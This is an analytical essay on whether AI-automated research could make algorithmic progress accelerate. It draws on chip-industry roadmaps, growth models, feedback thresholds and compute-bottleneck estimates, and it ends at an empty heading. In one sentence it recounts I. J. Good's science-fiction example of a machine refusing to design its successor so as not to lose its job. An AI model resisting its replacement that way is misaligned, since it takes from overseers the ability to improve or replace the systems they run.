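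## Did the chip industry set the pace of Moore's law itself?

Jones's equation treats the pace of progress as the result of research effort. For part of the history of Moore's law, the planned pace may instead have determined the effort. Chip companies and their suppliers agreed on how fast chips should improve, then spent what it took to keep to that pace. If so, AI that makes chip research easier could save them money without making chips improve any faster.

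### A schedule for the whole industry

Each new generation of chip manufacturing, called a node, makes the smallest features on a chip about 30% narrower. A circuit then takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit on the same silicon. According to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021), a new generation arrived roughly every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s. The number of transistors per chip more than doubled with each generation because chips also became larger and circuits more compact.

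In 1992 SEMATECH, an American research consortium, set out to shorten the interval to two years. Chipmakers and the US government had founded it, with a budget of $200 million a year, as American producers were losing ground to Japan (Flamm 2009, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*). Its main tool was the roadmap, a document in which chipmakers and their suppliers worked out which technologies the next generations would need, when each had to be ready, and which unsolved problems could hold up the rest.

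The first roadmaps were American. Editions appeared in 1992, 1994 and 1997, each looking 15 years ahead, and suppliers of equipment, materials and software used them as guidance (ITRS 2001). Much of the industry helped draft them. In Solid State Technology's *Semiconductor Industry Association Roadmap*, one of the organisers recalls that 650 people were invited to criticise a draft and 330 came. The roadmap became international when industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined. Its last edition appeared in 2016, although Flamm dates the last official one to 2012, around the time Intel and others reportedly withdrew.

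### Why companies kept to the same dates

A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, masks, measuring instruments and design software, and different companies make them. Production can start only when the last of these is ready. If nine suppliers need 20 months and the tenth needs 24, production can't start for 24 months.

A supplier that finishes early therefore gains little. It has paid for its research sooner but can't sell the product until the other parts exist, and by then the rest of the process may have changed. A chipmaker that wants to move early also has to wait, because it can't buy machines that nobody has finished.

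A late supplier holds up its customers, who may turn to a competitor, and a late chipmaker has to compete against cheaper chips. Flamm calculates that when each generation halves the cost of a transistor, costs fall by 21% a year if generations are three years apart and by almost 30% a year if they are two years apart. A company one year behind would then pay about 26% more per transistor than its rivals in the first case and about 41% more in the second.

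Each company does best by being ready on the date it expects the others to be ready, so more than one pace is possible. If everyone expects three years between chip generations, nobody gains much by finishing in two, and if everyone expects two, a company that takes three loses its customers. Technical difficulty limits how short the interval can be, but within that limit the pace depends on what the companies expect of each other. Those expectations can be hard to change. Flamm describes repeated calls to slow the two-year cycle so that companies could earn more from each generation. The calls had no effect because no company could count on its rivals to slow down too.

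### Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy

Before the international roadmap existed, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that steady technological trends persist partly because engineers and investors expect them to. His main example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the field broadly agreed on how much faster the machines would become, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 therefore decided that it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him that better chips would make it about four times as fast, so he used several processors to supply the remaining factor of 2.5.

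The expected rate pushed designers to keep up with it but also discouraged them from aiming much higher, since a faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail. MacKenzie accepts that the physical world limits which trends can last, and he doesn't claim that every prediction comes true if enough people believe it. He also pointed out that almost nobody had studied what caused Moore's law.

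Historians disagree about how early the law began to guide the industry. Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore designed the law as a tool to drive innovation and sell chips. Intel, which he co-founded in 1968, could keep to the law only if other companies developed the right materials and machines, so Moore and his colleagues promoted it throughout the industry and later helped to establish the roadmaps. But Moore told Mollick (2006) that he doubted anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. Mollick finds that the law's meaning changed several times as the industry changed, and that foreign competition in the late 1970s and 1980s did much to set its pace.

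Moore's recollection of his own influence is weak evidence either way. He came to think that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", a remark van Gerven quotes in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. The case for a self-fulfilling law is strongest from the 1990s, when companies wrote down their shared dates.

However, a straight trend line doesn't require a shared schedule. Costs have fallen roughly exponentially in many technologies whose makers never agreed on a schedule. The chip industry's schedule may explain why chips improved so regularly and at one particular rate, but it can't be the whole reason they kept improving.

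### What a schedule would mean for AI

Let S be the interval that the industry has agreed on, D the time the technical work would take with present tools, and a the factor by which AI speeds up that work. The interval between generations is the longer of the two:

interval = max(S, D/a)

Suppose that S is 24 months. If D is 20 months, companies have four months to spare, and AI that doubles the speed of research (a = 2) only increases the spare time to 14 months. They could leave that time unused, employ fewer people or improve the design further before the agreed date. If D is 30 months, companies are running late, and making research 25% faster would bring the interval down to 24 months. Any further speed-up would not shorten the interval until the industry agreed on a shorter one.

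Companies can renegotiate a schedule, as they did in the 1990s. A schedule would therefore probably delay AI's effect on the pace of chip development rather than prevent it, especially if one group of companies had much better AI than the others and stood to gain from speeding it up.

In the meantime, the effect would show up in research budgets. In the earlier example, stronger feedback eventually doubled the growth rate of density. If a schedule held that rate at 35% instead, companies would need to increase human effort by only 3.5% a year, half as fast as before. The density trend would not change, so a forecaster would also have to track research spending to see that AI had made progress cheaper.

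### Did the schedule or the difficulty set the pace?

There is some evidence that the schedule set the pace and some that technical difficulty did. If the schedule set it, new generations should arrive on the planned dates, and the interval between them should change when the plan does. If technical difficulty set it, companies should miss their dates by different amounts.

The speed-up of the 1990s came after SEMATECH had chosen its two-year goal. The 1994 roadmap planned for three-year intervals, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted two-year intervals. A chart in ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) compares the 1994 plan with what happened and shows the industry taking two years per generation instead of three. The 1999 edition scheduled a later generation, at 130 nanometres, for 2002, and the next edition moved it up to 2001.

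Prices suggest that the change was real. Flamm calculates that the price of microprocessors, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. Prices also depend on competition and demand, so not all of this difference comes from faster manufacturing progress.

These dates fit the idea that companies had been moving more slowly than technology allowed. But they don't fit the idea that a written schedule limits how fast companies move, since companies beat the 1994 plan, apparently treating its dates as something to improve on. SEMATECH also wasn't the only cause of the speedup. Competition was intensifying worldwide, and Flamm finds that Intel's manufacturing was three years behind that of memory makers in 1991, so Intel introduced generations every two years until it caught up in 1997. Companies may also have sped up by doing more research,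 in which case the three-year interval had not left much time unused.

The slowdown is better evidence for technical difficulty. Intel kept to its two-year cycle through 2014, but its next generation, called 10 nanometres, slipped until 2019. Intel had strong reasons to be on time and had even built the cycle into its marketing. Nvidia and AMD, which design graphics processors and pay other companies to make them, stayed on one generation from 2011 to 2016. They skipped the next one amid complaints from chip designers that transistors were no longer getting cheaper.

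The end of the roadmap probably didn't cause this slowdown. Intel's trouble came partly from attempting an unusually large increase in density and then producing too many faulty chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, introduced new generations in 2018 and 2020, after the last roadmap appeared. Its next two came in late 2022 and late 2025, so the gap between generations has lengthened from about two years to three.

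Long before chipmakers fell behind their two-year schedule, physical limits also increasingly restricted how much each generation improved. From 1995 to 2000, Intel's desktop processors became about 60% faster each year on standard tests. From 2005 the gain was only about 17–25% a year, mainly because heat prevented engineers from raising clock speeds. By Intel's figures, the area of a transistor shrank by 38% per generation between 2002 and 2012, instead of the usual 50%.

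Technical difficulty therefore seems to be the tighter limit at the frontier of manufacturing today. Faster research could shorten the interval again if the research is what takes the time.

### Factories, machines and wafers

Much of the time goes into physical work. A leading-edge chip factory costs about $20 billion or more. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. In Taiwan, this usually takes the company closer to two years. Leading-edge factories also need lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Each machine costs roughly $200 million or more, and customers typically wait 12 to 18 months for delivery.

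A silicon wafer passes through more than a thousand production steps, which takes three to four months for an advanced chip. This slows research as well as production, because engineers often have to see how one batch turned out before deciding what to change in the next.

Suppose developing a process takes six rounds of trial production, each with three months in the factory and one month of analysis, for a total of 24 months. AI that did the analysis instantly would cut the total only to 18 months. To save more, AI would have to reduce the number of rounds, for instance by predicting results well enough to skip some. Engineers already shorten many tests by running a wafer through only a few of the steps, and AI could help them choose which tests to run.

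Construction times don't limit the interval between generations in the same way, because companies overlap their projects. TSMC can build the factory for one generation while its researchers work on the next, so it can introduce a new generation every two years even if each factory takes three years to build. Construction mainly delays when faster research starts to produce more or better chips.

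### Yearly AI chips

The release dates of AI chips seem to contradict this. Nvidia used to introduce a new data-centre design about every two years, but in 2024 it announced that it would do so every year, and AMD did the same. Chip releases have become more frequent even though new manufacturing generations now arrive less often.

Nvidia can do this because most of its new chips don't need a new manufacturing generation.

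| Nvidia chip | Year of launch | TSMC generation | Year that generation entered production |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 2018 |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm family | 2020 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 5 nm family | 2020 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 5 nm family | 2020 |
| Rubin | planned for 2026 | 3 nm family | 2022 |

Three Nvidia launches in a row used versions of the same manufacturing generation, and their gains came from other sources, such as faster memory, less precise number formats and larger packages. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, but it joins two pieces of silicon, so each piece has only about 30% more. By the time of Rubin, Nvidia was using a manufacturing generation that was already four years old. It could speed up by adopting new generations sooner, but only until it caught up with the newest one.

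More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either. Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with its GB300 of 2025 implies that performance per dollar rose 36-fold in nine years, or about 49% a year, the same rate as for AI chips since 2023. The nine-year rate is based on only two chips, and the two periods overlap, so comparing the rates could easily miss a modest acceleration. But the comparison gives no sign that yearly releases have sped up progress.

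Nvidia's yearly schedule is a public target, and its suppliers have to plan around it. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected reports that manufacturing problems could delay the company's next systems (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). He did not address a rumour that a later product, a new type of server rack called Kyber, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). If the rumour is right, technical difficulty will have limited the pace even for a company with strong commercial reasons to keep to its schedule.

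### Does AI have a shared schedule?

AI developers have no equivalent of the chip roadmap. They compete with one another, keep much of their research secret, and have no shared schedule for when suppliers must have each new training method ready. They also have less need for one, because a developer that finds a better algorithm can usually use it in its next model without waiting for another company to invent a matching part.

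An effect closer to the one MacKenzie described in supercomputers may still exist in AI. Developers can see the published trends in computing and capability, and have to guess how good their rivals' next models will be. Those guesses can influence how much computing they buy and how large a training run they attempt. A developer with a large lead might also wait before releasing a better model, which would make progress look steadier from outside than it is. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are.

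AI companies depend on the chip industry's schedule for their hardware. They order chips and plan data centres years in advance, so part of the growth in training compute follows dates that suppliers have already set. Algorithmic progress depends much less on such dates. Developers don't need an industry-wide agreement to turn faster research on algorithms into better models, so if AI speeds up research, the trend in algorithmic efficiency should change sooner than the trend in chips.

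## When does feedback make growth accelerate?

If AI speeds up research on algorithms, algorithmic efficiency could move to a faster growth rate and stay there. Or each gain could make the next one arrive sooner, so the growth rate keeps rising. The outcome depends on whether AI adds to research effort faster than further progress gets harder.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The best-known argument for acceleration comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

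His premises establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how long that takes. Suppose that each machine is twice as good a designer as the one before, and that the first redesign takes a year. If every redesign needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. Even an endless series of redesigns would then fit into four years. If every redesign needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Each machine still designs a better one, but progress keeps slowing.

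Good considered one way the process could fail. In a science fiction story, a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. He offered only a guess about difficulty, that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. That guess doesn't cover how hard it would be to build the machines after the first ultraintelligent one. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's inference that an explosion would follow, but object that it need not if ideas become harder to find.

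### When AI does all the research

Jones's equation can supply the missing premise, because its exponent β measures how quickly percentage improvements get harder to find. To add the feedback, suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems come to need half as much computing to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort L then rises in proportion to A, the level of technology, and the equation becomes

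dA/dt = c · A^λ · A^(1−β) = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = c · A^(λ−β)

Chan and colleagues, who derive the same result, point out a weakness in the step from A to L. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure the computing needed to train a model, not to run it. When training takes less computing, a developer gets a more capable model instead of more copies, and one has to assume that this is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers. The effect could be larger, since many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, or it could be smaller.

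The returns to research, r, equal λ/β, and they determine how the growth rate changes.

- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology advances. Technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant. This is ordinary exponential growth, except that it no longer needs any growth in people or chips.
- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as technology advances, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

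The threshold for r is 1 because each doubling of technology doubles research effort here, which eventually yields r further doublings of technology. High returns alone don't cause acceleration. For chips, r was about five, but growth stayed steady because research effort rose far more slowly than chip density.

To see how growth changes over time, note that g changes at the rate (λ − β) · g². The solution is

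g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ − β) · g₀ · t)

This is the earlier formula for frozen effort with β replaced by β − λ. When λ is larger than β, the bottom of the fraction shrinks and reaches zero at

t* = 1 / ((λ − β) · g₀)

At t*, the growth rate and the level of technology both become infinite. This growth is hyperbolic, and t* is its finite-time singularity. The equation must stop describing the real world before then, but t* is still a useful measure of how quickly the acceleration builds.

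### Two examples

Suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research, so g₀ is ln 3, or about 1.1. Let λ be 1. If β is 2/3, then r is 1.5 and t* is about 2.7 years. If β is 4/3, then r is 0.75 and the growth rate halves in the same 2.7 years. The table compares both cases with r = 1, where the old trend continues, and shows growth rates as multiples of the starting rate.

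| Years | Efficiency, r = 1 | Growth rate, r = 1.5 | Efficiency, r = 1.5 | Growth rate, r = 0.75 | Efficiency, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.73 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.7 | 52 | 0.58 | 5.2 |
| 2.46 | 15 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.53 | 6.9 |
| 2.73 | 20 | infinite | infinite | 0.50 | 8.0 |

After one year, efficiency has risen 2.6-fold to 3.9-fold across the three cases. Published estimates of the present growth rate differ by more than that, so a forecaster with one year of data could hardly tell the cases apart. After two years, the highest figure is ten times the lowest.

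With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. The first takes nearly seven months and the tenth less than four weeks. Chan and colleagues do a similar calculation with exponents averaged from published estimates and a first doubling of 4.5 months. In their calculation, growth becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months if the exponents stay the same and nothing else holds research back.

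### Where the model comes from

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation and asked what would happen if research were automated too. When machines replace all the researchers in their model, output becomes infinite at a finite date, and a simplified version of the model gives the formula above for that date. They distinguish this from a milder explosion in which the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every moment.

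*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with a simple 1985 model in which doubling times shrink. Computers at first take two years to double in speed. If researchers who run on those computers then take over the work, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total, including the first. The model assumes no diminishing returns, which corresponds to β = 0.

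Aghion and colleagues regard diminishing returns as one of the main objections to an explosion. They give two reasons ideas may get harder to find. The first is that human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. AI could largely remove that burden because it can absorb far more of what is already known. The second is that researchers may have already made the easiest discoveries, and better researchers wouldn't change what is left to find. A β estimated from human research reflects both effects, so it could overstate how quickly AI would meet diminishing returns, though nobody knows by how much.

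### When AI does part of the research

People still do some of the research, so effort does not yet rise in full proportion to A. One simple way to describe this is

L = H^(1−s) · A^s

where H is human effort, s is the weight of AI in research, and the number of chips is again fixed. If H is fixed too, the growth rate varies with A^(λs−β), and it rises over time only if s is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. With r = 1.5, AI's weight has to exceed two-thirds. Aghion and colleagues likewise found that their model can reach infinity before machines have taken over every task.

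The weight s is an elasticity, not the share of code that AI writes. That share can be 80% while s is much lower.

Just above the threshold, acceleration is very slow. If growth again starts at a tripling each year, with r = 1.5, it reaches tenfold a year after 2.5 years if AI does everything. This takes about six years with s = 0.8 and about 25 with s = 0.7. A forecaster could easily mistake the case with s = 0.7 for an ordinary exponential trend.

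Below the threshold, feedback only raises the steady growth rate, as it did for chips. With s = 0.5, human effort growing at rate n sustains growth at 3n, compared with 1.5n if AI did none of the research. If the number of people stayed fixed, the growth rate would halve in about five and a half years.

The formula also assumes that enough AI can always make up for a shortage of people. If AI and people are strong complements, the tasks that only people can do limit everything else, and the threshold is much harder to reach.

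### Adding up the feedback paths

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that does not require constant exponents. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to everything it affects, and label each arrow with an elasticity. A feedback path is any route from the level of technology, A, to the flow of improvements, dA/dt. Multiplying the elasticities along a path gives its strength, and adding up the paths gives the total elasticity:

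total elasticity = direct path + path through AI capabilities

Through the direct path, past discoveries affect later ones with an elasticity of 1 − β. Through the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI produces further improvements. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the two paths' elasticities sum to more than 1. Technology that is 1% more advanced then produces improvements more than 1% faster, so the growth rate rises even when no outside input grows.

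If β is again 2/3, the direct path has a strength of 0.33. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable at research, and 1% more capable AI raises the flow of improvements by 0.5%, the path through AI adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total is 0.73, which is below 1, so progress would slow without growth in outside inputs. For progress to accelerate instead, the path through AI would need a strength above 0.67. Under full automation, that path's strength is λ, so the total is 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

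One weak link weakens the whole feedback path. For example, AI may be extremely useful to researchers today, but it adds little to the feedback if better algorithms no longer make it much more useful. The sum can also include paths through chips and revenue, but the calculation is more complicated when several quantities build up together.

The condition also refers only to the abilities that AI uses in research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could get better and better at optimising algorithms, where it can check its own results quickly, while its broader abilities improve no faster than before. Progress in algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate before progress on economically useful tasks, which might not accelerate at all.

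### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a closely related threshold from the theory of stability. He asks whether a small extra improvement in AI grows or fades as it passes through successive rounds of development, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. His "recursive reproduction number" is

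R = χ · a / σ

Here a is the gain in later research productivity that an improvement in AI would bring if developers could use all of it. The fraction χ is the part of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. The last term, σ, is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one round to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

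In the equations above, R equals r when AI does all the research and r · s when it does part of it, so both approaches give the same threshold. Burtsev's version separates the speed of progress from the strength of the feedback. More money or researchers speed up progress but cancel out of R, just as the constant c affects when growth reaches infinity but not whether it does. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that acceleration is self-sustaining.

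The model also includes the delay before an improvement leads to better research. An extra gain can grow at most R-fold per round, however fast the research goes. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year.

Gains can also pass between developers. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also benefits from the other's advances with a strength of 0.4. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because equal gains at both would reproduce at 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. A forecaster who studied only one company would miss this combined effect.

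### Large accelerations that do not sustain themselves

The growth rate can also jump because AI adds a large amount of effort at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least several million researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Effective effort would rise by much less if there weren't enough computing power for experiments, but it could still rise steeply.

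Suppose that full automation multiplies research effort by ten overnight, with λ = 1 and r = 0.75. Efficiency immediately grows ten times as fast, but its growth then starts to slow. After about two and a half years, efficiency is back to tripling each year and has risen 1,000-fold, which would have taken more than six years on the old trend.

The earlier example with r = 1.5 and no initial jump also reached 1,000-fold at that date, so two measurements two and a half years apart would be identical in the two cases. But by then, growth in the r = 1.5 example has climbed to ten times its old rate, and the equation reaches infinity about three months later. In the other case, growth is back at its old rate and still slowing. A forecaster would need measurements taken in between to tell the two cases apart.

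Ord makes the same point with a constant speed-up. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, but the shape of the curve would not change. Burtsev simulates a case in which R stays below 1. Without feedback, AI gets halfway to its upper limit after 24 years and 80% of the way after 96. Weak feedback shortens these times by about 3 and 22 years. Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, but they show that feedback too weak to sustain an acceleration can still have an effect that builds up over time.

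### Accelerations that last only for a while

All the formulas with constant exponents wrongly imply that once r is above 1, it stays there. As Chan and colleagues note, r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. It could fall much earlier. In another of Burtsev's simulations, R rises a little above 1 and drops back well before the halfway point. AI still reaches that point after 13 years instead of 24, because it keeps the progress made during the acceleration. A new research approach could then raise R again and start another acceleration.

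Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect them because AI helps with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose that two parts of training each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if that part becomes 100 times as efficient, training still needs 50.5% of the original computing, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, optimisation can at most double its speed on that chip.

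Training time can also be a limit. The equations treat every improvement as helping research immediately and ignore the roughly three months needed to train a leading model. In the example with r = 1.5, each doubling takes less than three months from about month 20 onwards. Developers could avoid some of the wait by improving existing models or shortening training runs.

Ord calls the time taken by one round of the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date if this time cannot fall below some fixed minimum. Only a finite number of rounds then fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still accelerate enormously, since each round may add a larger percentage than the last. But if each round adds about the same percentage, Ord expects growth to speed up while the rounds get shorter. He expects it to then follow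 a new, much faster exponential trend once the rounds can get no shorter, and to level off as AI approaches some upper limit.

A few rounds of faster progress are therefore weak evidence of how long an acceleration will last. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, likewise concludes that when systems improve their own methods of improvement, gains over a limited number of generations do not imply that the acceleration will continue.

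## What if some research inputs cannot be automated?

Even if AI could do everything that researchers do, AI research would still need computing power for experiments, data to train on and time for training runs to finish. Running more AI researchers doesn't give a developer more of these. If research can't do without them, each addition of AI labour helps less than the last.

### Labour and experimental computing

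Economists usually describe such cases with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula. Research effort L combines experimental computing K with labour N, which is the work of people and AI together:

L = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

All three quantities equal 1 at today's levels. The weight α is the elasticity of research effort with respect to computing at those levels. The exponent ρ describes how well one input can replace the other, and economists often convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes when ρ is above 0 (σ above 1) and complements when ρ is below 0 (σ below 1). When ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α · N^(1−α).

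If K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, N^ρ shrinks towards zero as AI labour (N) grows without limit, and research effort approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, when ρ = −0.2, and 0.5^(−2), or 4, when ρ = −0.5. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats these ceilings as the fastest possible speed of algorithmic progress on today's chips, relative to the present speed. The table shows how quickly research approaches them.

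| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, all the speeds lie between 1.8 and 3.2, so early data could hardly separate them.

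The weights matter as much as ρ. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of spending. If computing takes two-thirds of the budget instead of half, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8. If computing takes one-third, the ceiling rises to 243.

Once research effort reaches the ceiling, progress continues, but effort is constant again, so growth slows as it does after a freeze. Take λ = 1 and β = 2/3, the values that gave runaway growth when AI did all the research. With a ceiling of 32 and unlimited labour from the first day, algorithmic efficiency would rise about 180-fold in 16 months, which is nearly five years of progress on the old trend. By then, growth would have fallen to a tripling each year. With a ceiling of four, growth would fall to that rate after one year, and efficiency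 would have risen only eightfold.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for explosive growth when the stock of chips is fixed and AI can do everything a human researcher does. The conditions are given below in terms of the returns to research, r.

- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the model without computing.
- If σ equals 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − α). That is 2 if computing has a weight of one-half and 3 if it has a weight of two-thirds.
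- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that percentage improvements get easier to find as technology advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would let a constant number of human researchers produce an explosion without help from AI. So an explosion from software alone is plausible only if σ is at least 1.

### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 1% more computing per employee, σ is 1 and the split of the budget between computing and wages doesn't change. If they use 2% more, σ is 2 and computing's share grows.

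The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database. Wages came from financial statements where available and otherwise mostly from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu based the price of computing on rental rates for the chips each company probably used.

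They fitted the data in two ways. The first uses labour and total research computing as the inputs. The second replaces total research computing with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research computing divided by the computing needed to train the company's models. The table gives their estimates of σ for both versions and for several checks.

| Data or method | σ with total research computing | σ with near-frontier experiments |
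|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main estimate in the first version implies that computing and labour are strong substitutes. In the second version, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) is −0.10, which implies that they are close to perfect complements. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

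The same purchases support opposite conclusions because the two versions use different prices. A unit of computing became much cheaper, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But models grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. If those experiments are the true input, companies spent a growing share on them even though their price rose faster than wages, which suggests that companies couldn't replace them with labour.

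Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. A later estimate is that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

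The first estimate has problems too. If total computing were the right input, accounting for model size should not have changed σ, but it changed σ completely. Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar, yet with different computing prices the first estimate falls below 1, which would make the inputs complements. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still put the ceiling at around 300-fold, so a shortage of computing would matter only late in an acceleration.

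### Must experiments grow with the models?

A developer that has as much computing for research as for its largest training run can do 100 tests if each uses 1% of that run's computing. If the next model needs five times as much computing and research computing also grows fivefold, the developer can still do only 100 tests at 1% of the new run's computing, but it can do 500 if tests of the old size remain informative.

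In an acceleration driven by software alone, the number of chips doesn't grow. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't let a developer run more near-frontier experiments, because they increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the largest model by the same factor. Skill at extrapolating from small tests helps, but a fixed level of skill gives only a one-time gain. A developer that can learn as much from a test at one-thousandth of full size can run 1,000 times as many useful tests, but no more than that. To keep computing from holding research back, AI would have to learn from ever smaller tests relative to the best model.

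Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can predict large-scale results. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and more research might improve such predictions. But researchers may learn little from a small test about what works at the largest scale. If they had relied on small tests, for example, they would have underrated the transformer.

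Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how a fixed supply of chips could limit progress. In it, capability equals algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, but efficiency counts only up to the level of training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until the developer has more chips.

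They also suggest a less pessimistic reading of the past. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more and more computing power. If chips ran short, developers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### The case for a computing bottleneck

Before these estimates, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warned that better software may do little to reduce the computing that experiments need. It also noted that hardware and software had improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because faster hardware let researchers try more complex algorithms.

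Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* reports that, of the software fields it considers, AI had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest algorithmic progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but as Epoch AI acknowledges, it doesn't show how well labour could replace them.

Epoch AI draws on evidence from other industries, including a study of American manufacturing that puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 0.7. In the formula with equal weights, σ = 0.7 gives a ceiling of about fivefold. Epoch AI expects that complementarity this strong would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency rose tenfold.

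Epoch AI also notes that software libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment had already taken over much of researchers' work without dramatically speeding up research, as one would expect if the remaining tasks limited overall progress. This evidence dates from early 2025, when AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so it is of little use for judging the effect of agents that carry out whole experiments. Epoch AI calls its evidence low-quality but concludes that an explosion from software alone is unlikely.

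### Replies to the bottleneck argument

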